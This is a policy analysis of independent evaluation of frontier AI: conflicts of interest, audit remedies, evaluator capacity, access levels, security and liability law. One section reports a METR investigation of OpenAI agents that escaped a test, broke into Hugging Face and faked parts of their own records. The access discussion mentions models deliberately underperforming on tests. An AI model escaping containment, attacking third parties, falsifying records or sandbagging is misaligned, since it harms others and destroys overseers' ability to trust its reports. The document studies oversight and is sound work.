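A ban on result-based fees stops a developer from paying more for a favourable report, and it is easy to write into a contract. But an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

Cooling-off periods limit moves between developers and evaluators so that nobody judges a recent or likely future employer. They don't protect the evaluator's income or cover every personal stake. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that evaluators who used to work at AI companies may hold shares they can't sell yet.

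Rotation limits how many years an evaluator can work for one client, so the evaluator has less future income from that client to protect. But it has to find its next client among the same few developers, so a reputation for leniency still helps it get work. Rotation also forces the evaluator to leave just when it understands the company well.

Random assignment takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, so evaluators can no longer win business by being lenient. Paying evaluators from a common fund stops a developer from withholding a fee, but it does little to discourage leniency if the developer still picks the evaluator.

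Rechecks and inspections make it more likely that someone will notice a bad report. In a recheck, a second team repeats some of the tests. An inspector reads the first team's files and judges whether the evidence supports that team's conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act and the two states' laws mostly adopt the weaker remedies.

| Remedy | FRONTIER Act | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on result-based fees | Yes for the yearly compliance audit; left to the licensing rules for IVOs | Yes for IVOs | Yes |
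| Cooling-off period | Left to the licensing rules for IVOs | 12 months for people moving from a client to its audit; none afterwards | No express rule |
| Rotation | No | No | No |
| Random assignment | No | No | No |
| Payment from a common fund | No | No | No |
| Rechecks | When the Under Secretary asks | No | No |
| Inspection by a public body | The Under Secretary can demand an IVO's files, but the bill sets no inspection schedule | The state may investigate registered auditors | No |

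The recheck power in the U.S. House bill is the most useful of these. However, the Under Secretary would have to decide how often to use it and insist that a different IVO do the recheck, because the bill specifies neither.

None of the three takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as the proposed ASSURE Act would.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

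Gujarat's regulator already certified each four-person audit team and checked it again every two years. Team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

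The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
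- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Auditors tended to report figures just under the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

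Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants with the new rules. The firms had the same skills and certificates at both kinds of plant, so the change must have come mainly from their incentives. False reporting didn't stop completely, as auditors still reported more particle readings just under the limit than the rechecks found.

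Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, mostly because they discharged less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. The proportion of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator usually reserved closure warnings and power cuts for the worst violations.

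Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would have reason to stay lenient even with some rechecks. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

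The old system combined certification, rotation and the threat of losing approval, but it still produced reports that the regulator considered useless for enforcement.

### How frontier AI differs

Random assignment works less well with only a few developers. An auditor in Gujarat could upset one plant's owner without losing much future work. If three evaluators drew lots each year for five developers, each evaluator would soon work with all of them again. An evaluator that upset a developer could still lose favours that the draw doesn't control, such as early access to a model for its own research.

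Rechecking 20% of the audits of five developers would also mean only one recheck a year, which would provide almost no information about most evaluators. Rechecking a fifth of the tests in every audit would be better.

A more serious problem is that there is no simple way to measure a frontier AI model. Gujarat's auditors and the teams that rechecked their work used the same equipment and standard procedures, but two competent AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because one used more tokens or better tools. A bonus for matching the recheck would penalise an evaluator that found a dangerous ability the second team missed. Evaluators should therefore get a fixed fee, and someone should investigate large differences between the two sets of results before deciding who was wrong.

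Rechecks suit compliance audits better than they suit judgments about whether a company's framework is strict enough, which a second audit could not settle. If an auditor reports that a company ran every biology test its framework promised, a second auditor can look for the records and get a fairly clear answer.

A frontier developer is also harder to understand than a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. For a company-wide audit, a random assignment of two or three years would probably be a sensible compromise. The draw should include only evaluators approved for that kind of work and exclude any with ties to the developer or its competitors.

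### Inspecting the auditors

In the US, companies choose and pay their own auditors, but a public inspector checks the auditors' work. These rules date from the collapse of the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended auditors' self-regulation and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

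An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US listed company. Its application covers its clients and the fees they pay, its quality controls, and any legal or disciplinary proceedings against it. This registration works more like a licence, because it is mandatory and the PCAOB can revoke it.

The Act also gave a committee of independent directors the power to choose the auditor, and it restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Lead partners must rotate, but a company can keep the same audit firm. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it.

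The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board must then publish a report, so anyone can compare firms. A deficiency is a fault in the audit and doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte.

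Inspections show how often approved auditors can fall short. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined in 2024, down from nearly half the year before. For the Big Four firms, the rate of serious deficiencies was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Two smaller national firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the rate across all audits may well be lower.

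In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the sudden improvement is real. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, too large a drop to attribute to chance. Kramer calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17% if their earlier trend had continued.

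Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. Firms can also challenge a draft report in private. Kramer admits this is speculation. The inspectors may also have chosen a different mix of audits, which could explain some of the drop. But outsiders can't tell, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' challenges secret.

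An inspector for frontier evaluators would need protection from the same kind of pressure. It should at least publish how many draft findings it dropped and why. Unlike the PCAOB, which examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four, it could inspect every frontier audit with a small team because there would be so few. Firms then couldn't hope that a particular audit would go uninspected.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

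Evaluators can feel pressure from a developer even when they take no fee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money may still depend on them for computing power. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models, enough to pay for a whole AAL-1 audit by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. It needed the credits because the agents' records were too long for three people to read and had to be analysed with other AI agents. Separately, thieves used a stolen METR key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that an unnamed developer had supplied free, according to Infosecurity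 Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, which excluded a later compromise of its own systems. It could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. METR agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. But OpenAI invited METR back twice when METR pointed out gaps in the data, and the number of agent records METR could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300.

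The report was unflattering. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had faked parts of their own records. It also said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report noted.

But METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that a common fund wouldn't be enough, because an evaluator that depends on an invitation has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays it. A legal right of access, which the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs, would reduce that pressure.

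### The dispute over contact with METR

Evaluators also depend on a developer's staff to explain its systems and find the right data. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

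Korbak says OpenAI orally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the dismissal. Wang says OpenAI cited access to an executive's email. OpenAI says all three dismissed researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information, but it hasn't published details or linked the dismissals to METR. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

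The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply cutting outside auditors' access. Even if that doesn't happen, employees who don't know what they may safely tell an evaluator will probably say less. An IVO's legal right to interview staff would be of little use if the staff were afraid to talk. Before an assessment starts, the developer and evaluator should agree in writing on what employees may share and who decides doubtful cases. A law could also protect employees who keep to that agreement.

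### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators instead of the developers doing so. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was between $10 million and $50 million per company when they wrote in July 2025. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even the smallest contribution might pay for several AAL-2 audits and the computing power that METR had to accept as a gift.

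An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would also approve evaluators, at least at first, requiring them to have a record of red teaming and good security. Accreditation bodies would take over approvals once suitable standards existed. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

The plan would remove the developer's control over both selection and payment, which none of the three laws does. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund, and they don't say what would stop a company from leaving after a bad report. The fund would also become the main customer for frontier evaluations, so an evaluator that displeased the fund's managers could lose most of its work at once.

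Legislators could fix the first problem by making the contribution compulsory. The fund could address the second by choosing at random among the evaluators approved for each job, as the researchers did in Gujarat, which would give its managers few chances to favour particular evaluators.

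## Whether enough evaluators could qualify and get access

Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators, which is currently small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The British AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body and developers can't hire it as their auditor.

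### Supply and demand

Brundage and colleagues name 13 organisations outside government that evaluate frontier models or helped to found the AI Evaluator Forum. These organisations do quite different work, and some have never tested an unreleased model. The large audit firms, which aren't among the 13, could supply many more people, but mostly for other tasks.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | What it could do now | What it mostly lacks |
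|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and behaviour testers | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio (biological risks), Irregular (cyber) | Test models for particular dangers | Staff to audit a whole company |
| Safeguard testers | FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Haize Labs | Try to break a model's safeguards | Experience of auditing company controls |
| Accounting and security audit firms | The Big Four; firms that certify information security | Check records, controls and ordinary computer security | Knowledge of how frontier models fail |

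Demand comes from only a few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, which is also a reasonable guess for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The Illinois law has a lower revenue threshold of $500 million. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered by the law. The law will also cover other large technology companies if they train a big enough model, so ten companies in total is a cautious estimate.

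Ten compliance audits a year would need only 15 full-time staff if each audit took six people three months. An accounting firm could supply most of the team and hire a few specialists.

The FRONTIER Act's assessments would be much harder to staff, because they cover more than compliance and continue all year. If assessing each developer took 15 people, assessing five would take 75. METR and Apollo together had at most 70 employees in January, including managers and people doing other research. Each assessment could need half or twice as many people, but even half would take up much of the private sector's specialist staff.

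Fortune's August article argues that independent verification doesn't lack technical talent, citing organisations such as METR. That is probably right for a few assessments. But the same article says most frontier safety expertise is within the developers, and the Council on Foreign Relations critique notes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could soon give most developers a basic audit, but couldn't meet demand if every developer wanted the highest levels of assurance.

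Evaluators could grow by hiring from developers, but cooling-off periods would slow this. Fear of lawsuits could also shrink the effective supply of evaluators, because they have far less money than developers and might sensibly refuse to assess the most dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would largely remove that fear for IVOs.

### What each level of access allows

A qualified evaluator can still do poor work if it has too little access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, which are separate from the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues use to rate a whole audit.

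| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What the evaluator could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | The model's standing instructions, topics excluded from training, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
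| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each possible next word, and the safety filters' responses | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | A more reliable upper estimate of ability, and how safeguards stand up to targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Also the model's full internal calculations and more control over its further training | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, including signs that the model is hiding an ability, and whether the developer's reported results are sound |

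Further training matters because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it can still answer. An AL1 evaluator can try different prompts and test a version with fewer safeguards. An AL2 evaluator can also train the model on examples of the task and see whether the ability appears. An AL3 evaluator can examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

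Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum that the EU Code of Practice requires and AL2 as the current state of the art, though the European Commission might read the Code differently. The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 days.

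A week of access is usually enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones or repeat those that fail. More information doesn't make up for this, because the evaluator has no time to read it. Technical problems can also use up much of the week. Brundage and colleagues describe strict query limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who update a model midway through testing and invalidate earlier results. Some developers also won't promise to keep an evaluator's questions out of their training data, which could make the test unreliable for the next model.

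According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations haven't included access to developers' live internal systems. Without it, an evaluator can report what a model does in a test but can't easily judge whether the company would notice the same behaviour internally. The paper proposes placing evaluators inside the company, either on site or with remote access like an employee's.

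A licence alone wouldn't improve any of this. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would help because it gives IVOs a legal right of access and requires them to describe any material limits on that access in their reports. The bill sets no minimum time for testing a new model, though the Under Secretary could add one to the requirements for assessments.

### Security as a condition of access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) identifies seven security risks. Someone could steal the model, learn enough to build a similar one, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. Someone could also leak material by accident, steal an evaluator's login details, or keep using access that should have ended. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the framework for RUSI, a British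 defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

The framework rates each risk as low, medium or high for different kinds of access. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Ordinary queries are among the least dangerous, but a competitor could still use large numbers of answers to train a copy. These ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings are most useful as a checklist for matching precautions to the access an evaluator wants.

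In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The theft of METR's key this year shows that even an experienced evaluator can lose control of its credentials.

The framework's precautions include computing environments from which nobody can export the model, logins that expire, records of each session and staff screening. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report breaches. Evaluators would have to pass an assessment of their "security posture" before getting access.

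Official approval could include that last check. If five developers each checked the same ten evaluators, they would do 50 checks in total. An approving body could do ten and share the results. OpenAI already vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but passing that check doesn't help a researcher get access at another company.

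A shared check would also make it harder for a developer to turn an evaluator away on security grounds. The developer could still require precautions for a particular model, but it would have to explain what the official check had missed. It could still simply refuse access, though, unless evaluators had a legal right to it.

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs deep access but doesn't require them to address their own security when they apply. The Under Secretary could add that requirement, ideally with stricter standards for deeper access. An evaluator that only sends queries might need expiring logins and a secure place to store the answers. One that handles a model's internals should also have screened staff and a protected computing environment, and should have to show that it can contain a model during a cyber test.

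### The cost of strict entry rules

Strict rules could leave very few qualified IVOs. If only three qualify and five developers must each hire one, at least one IVO will have two or more clients. If that IVO loses its licence, its clients must replace it with one of the other two, which may be fully booked or have a conflict of interest. Officials would also struggle to find a different IVO to recheck a disputed result.

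Connecticut's new AI law lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multiyear pilot, according to AI Frontiers. A small group is easier to supervise, but the cap could keep out a better applicant that applies after all five places are filled.

In other occupations, licensing reduces the supply of workers by an estimated 17% to 27% on average, according to Peter Blair and Bobby Chung's *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), which compared US states along their shared borders. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, concluded that most research had not found that licensing improved quality or safety, though it noted that quality is hard to measure.

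The finding on supply applies only partly to evaluators. These studies concern individuals in established occupations, who would have customers even without licensing. The FRONTIER Act would license organisations and also create most of the demand for their work. That demand could attract more people than the entry rules keep out. People without a licence could keep testing models or work for an IVO. But the number of specialists can't rise quickly, so strict rules would probably mean higher prices and longer waits in the first few years.

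The finding on quality is a reason to avoid requirements that only look demanding, such as a particular degree or many years in business. It is weaker evidence against testing evaluators directly. Someone who gets a bad haircut can go elsewhere next time, but the public may never learn that an evaluator missed a dangerous ability. Loose rules would also weaken the case for deeper access, since a developer could reasonably refuse to show a model's internals to a firm that had qualified just by filling in a form.

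### Ways to widen the pool

Subcontracting would help most at first. An accounting firm could lead an assessment and bring in SecureBio for the biology tests and Irregular for the cyber tests. Under the FRONTIER Act the IVO would stay responsible, which partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern that responsibility can become unclear when several organisations share the work.

Subcontracting doesn't create more specialists. Three applicants could all name the same biology team in their plans, and each plan might look adequate on its own. The Under Secretary should ask how many weeks each subcontractor has promised to each IVO, and count each week only once. The bill also leaves subcontractors' legal protection unclear, because a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. A small specialist might refuse the work unless Congress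 clarified this.

If evaluators could be approved for a narrow scope, a good biology group could qualify without learning to audit a company's governance. The FRONTIER Act has no separate licence for part of an assessment, so that group would have to work under an IVO. With an additional approval for specialists, officials could check the group's competence and security once and any IVO could then hire it, though someone would still have to judge the company as a whole.

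Provisional approval could help new firms get started. An approving body might let a firm work at AL1 for a year, while an experienced evaluator repeats some of its tests, before granting it deeper access. This would suit model testing better than the IVO's full job, because an inexperienced firm doing that job could wrongly tell the government that a developer's safeguards were adequate. The approval should expire unless the firm passes a full assessment, because officials short of evaluators would be tempted to keep renewing it.

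Shared secure facilities would make it cheaper for evaluators to enter the field. A university group could use screened rooms and protected computers run by a public body instead of building its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest secure enclaves, but current versions require all parties to be online at the same time and need to become more efficient for large computations. A facility holding several companies' models would attract thieves and spies. It would be safer to leave each model on its developer's servers and share only the screening, workspaces and access software.

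The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress each year on the IVO market, which would help Congress judge whether these measures were working. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity and independence, and identify barriers to entry. It could also recommend changes to the law. Because a count alone could be misleading, the GAO should report how many assessments IVOs could staff for each kind of risk and how often developers limited IVOs' access.

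The first report would be due a year after the bill became law. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first IVO got its licence a year later, the second report could arrive on 1 January 2029, the day developers had to have an IVO. Congress would then learn of a shortage too late to prevent it. An extra report six months earlier would help, especially if the bill let the Under Secretary postpone the requirement for developers that had tried and failed to find an IVO.

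## What legal weight an approved evaluator's findings should carry

Approving a bad evaluator does more harm when evaluators' findings carry more legal weight. Suppose a developer expects injury claims to cost it an average of $10 million a year. A certificate that defeats those claims in court is worth up to $10 million a year, whichever approved evaluator issues it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the developer could afford to pay far more than that for an evaluator certain to approve it. If the certificate is only one piece of evidence, its value depends on whether it persuades the court, and a careless evaluator's certificate may not.

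California first planned to protect certified developers from injury lawsuits, then decided to treat an audit as evidence. The FRONTIER Act would protect the evaluator instead of the developer.

### How California's protection for developers shrank

In March 2025, SB 813 offered an affirmative defence in suits over injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application. A defendant could escape liability by showing that a designated private body had certified the model or application at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. Fathom's own design would also have excluded reckless and grossly negligent conduct from the defence.

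The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, called this "near total immunity". That was fair in practice, because once the defendant had raised the defence and proved that the certificate was valid at the time, its own carelessness wouldn't matter.

The defence extended beyond developers. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. Read literally, the bill would even have let the certifier use its own certificate as a defence.

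McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. Under the 1 May 2025 version, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, unless the injured person produced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. Companies that only used the model lost their protection. The change was bigger than it sounds, because an injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would mainly have helped developers dispose of claims with little evidence.

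According to the successive texts published by CalMatters, the presumption was removed in January 2026 and the Assembly added a weaker provision in July. Under the final law, if an auditor followed a standard "identified" under that law, the audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

That provision doesn't mention IVOs, so an audit by an organisation the state hasn't designated could count just as much. It is also unclear which standards qualify, because the Legislature dropped the commission that would have written them. BSA objected that the law gives undefined standards a role in lawsuits. The Government Operations Agency could publish a list of the audit standards it considers "identified".

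### The FRONTIER Act's protection for evaluators

The U.S. House of Representatives bill makes an IVO immune from federal and state claims over losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The wording is broad enough to cover claims by the developer that hired the IVO as well as claims by victims. The bill gives developers no protection from injury suits.

The IVO only needs to have held a licence at the time of its assessment. If officials later found that they had licensed an incompetent organisation, revoking the licence wouldn't restore injured people's right to sue. The Under Secretary would therefore also be deciding whom injured people could sue when granting a licence.

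The sole exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other medical products in public health emergencies. The IVO must have acted:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit.

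An injured person would have to prove all three. An evaluator that ran a careless or even reckless test would keep its immunity.

The injured person would also need "clear and convincing" evidence that the misconduct occurred and caused the injury. This is a higher standard than in most civil claims, which only have to be more likely true than not. An IVO that acted consistently with its duties under the bill and the Under Secretary's rules and guidance could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

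The case would have to go to a federal court, where the injured person couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal and the court ruled on any such request. Evidence of a wrongful purpose would probably be in those documents, so many claims could fail before the injured person saw them.

Businesses would be worse off still, because the exception doesn't cover property damage, even though more than $1 billion of it counts as a catastrophic risk. An electricity company that lost $2 billion couldn't recover anything from an IVO that had deliberately lied about the model.

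The immunity probably wouldn't apply to smaller incidents, such as one that injured ten people and did little damage. Ordinary state law would decide whether those people could sue the IVO. The bill also gives no immunity to the third parties that carry out its yearly compliance audits. But because the immunity belongs to the IVO and isn't expressly limited to its assessment work, a licensed firm that also did audits might claim immunity for those too. That would give audit firms a reason to seek a licence regardless of their skill at testing models.

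### One injury under each set of rules

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to write software that disables the safety controls at a chemical plant. The escaping gas seriously injures 60 people, including Elena, who lives nearby. An approved evaluator had tested the model's safeguards and found them adequate, and the model's certificate was still valid. The evaluator was honest but had carelessly tried too few attacks, and a careful evaluator would have found the weakness the criminals used. The developer had also ignored a warning from its own staff.

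Without special rules, Elena could sue the developer for negligence. She would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this helped cause her injury. The developer would probably blame the criminals. A claim against the evaluator would be harder. She had never hired it or read its report, so she would first have to persuade the court that it owed her a duty of care.

| Rules | What Elena must prove against the developer | What she must prove against the evaluator |
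|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Intentional misconduct | Intentional misconduct, if the evaluator could rely on its own certificate |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Negligence, with evidence that overcomes the presumption of reasonable care | Negligence, including a duty of care to her |
| SB 813, final law | Negligence; the court may consider the audit | Negligence, including a duty of care to her |
| FRONTIER Act | Negligence under state law | Wilful misconduct, by clear and convincing evidence |

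Under the March 2025 version, Elena would almost certainly lose to the developer. The staff warning shows that the developer was careless, perhaps badly so, but not that it meant to hurt anyone. She would probably lose to the evaluator too.

Two months later, the same warning would probably have overcome the presumption. She would then have had to prove negligence in the usual way.

Under the final California law, the developer could tell the court about the evaluator's work if a safeguard test counts as an audit and the evaluator followed an identified standard. Elena could call an expert to testify that the evaluator tried too few attacks. The court could then give the audit little weight, even if the state had designated the evaluator as an IVO. California's decision to designate an evaluator therefore matters less, because the court can examine the work itself.

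Under the FRONTIER Act, Elena could still sue the developer, because the bill leaves states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. The IVO's published report might help the developer if it found the safeguards adequate, or Elena if it contained a warning that the developer had ignored. The bill exempts the full reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests, so she would have to seek the full report from the developer through the court.

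Her claim against the evaluator would fail, because the evaluator was careless but had no wrongful purpose. She might still receive full compensation from the developer, which could probably afford it, since only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years have to hire an IVO. A larger disaster could produce more claims than even such a company could pay. In most cases, though, the immunity would affect how carefully evaluators work more than it would affect compensation.

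### Whether developers need legal protection

Supporters of the 2025 bill hoped legal protection would persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. According to the bill's findings, less litigation risk would encourage investment, and a group of academics and civil society experts said the plan would bring legal clarity. The law firm Pillsbury called the defence a "certification shield" and suggested that companies include certification in their legal and insurance planning.

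Developers deciding whether to pay for an audit would value a legal shield, but it doesn't seem to have decided companies' positions on SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill in April 2025, when it offered the strongest protection. Anthropic supported the final version, which offers almost none, because it wanted qualified outsiders to "check the homework" of developers. Companies that support the law may still not buy audits, however, and California won't know how many developers will volunteer until it has designated some IVOs.

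The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the liability shield would make developers less careful. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to keep looking for dangers after it releases a product. A certified developer would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, and a company using its model would be legally safer if it didn't look for problems, because knowing about them might make its conduct seem intentional.

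The committee also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, since a certifier that did poor work risked losing only its designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify, so it might have sold the certificates itself.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, made the best argument against the shield. Courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards and reasonable safety practices, so if a certifier's standards are good, a developer can use them to show it was careful. A special defence therefore makes the most difference when the standards are poor, which is when an injured person most needs to challenge them.

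Developers can fairly reply that courts decide only after harm has occurred, and that two juries might judge the same safeguards differently. A presumption of reasonable care would give developers a little more certainty, but it would be safer to wait to grant it until officials can reliably tell good evaluators from bad ones. The presumption might not prevent much litigation. The state Senate's fiscal analysis warned that it could make trials more complex and add to the courts' costs.

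### Evaluators' liability and insurance

The case for protecting evaluators from liability is stronger than the case for protecting developers. An evaluator with 50 employees might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and then face billions in claims over a model it didn't build and couldn't stop the developer from releasing. Even a careful evaluator could go bankrupt defending itself, so only firms with little to lose might be willing to evaluate the most dangerous models.

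But the FRONTIER Act protects evaluators from much more than ruinous liability. After a catastrophe, a careless IVO would owe the victims nothing, so the government would have to catch poor work through its own oversight. The exemption for IVOs that follow the rules also makes the quality of those rules very important. If the Under Secretary approved a plan with a weak biology test, an IVO could run the test as planned, miss a dangerous ability and still have a complete defence to a claim of wilful misconduct.

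None of these proposals expressly makes evaluators liable for ordinary negligence. California's final law does not address evaluators' liability, so general negligence law applies. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors, unless they can claim an IVO's immunity. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups said auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence.

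Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 813 requires evaluators to carry insurance. Auditors and engineers commonly buy professional liability insurance, which pays claims over careless work, so an evaluator could probably insure its routine work too. It would have much more trouble insuring against a catastrophe, because insurers have no record of such losses to base a price on, and one incident could produce claims far above any limit they would accept. Insurance also wouldn't help much with the one kind of claim the FRONTIER Act allows after a catastrophe, because insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing.

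A cap on liability would be better than immunity. Congress could make IVOs liable for negligence up to, say, three times their yearly fee from the developer, and require them to insure that amount. An IVO with a $5 million contract would then risk $15 million. Split among 60 people as badly hurt as Elena, that would be only $250,000 each, so they would still depend mainly on the developer for compensation. But insurers might agree to cover that fixed sum, and they would have reason to examine an evaluator's methods and charge careless firms more.
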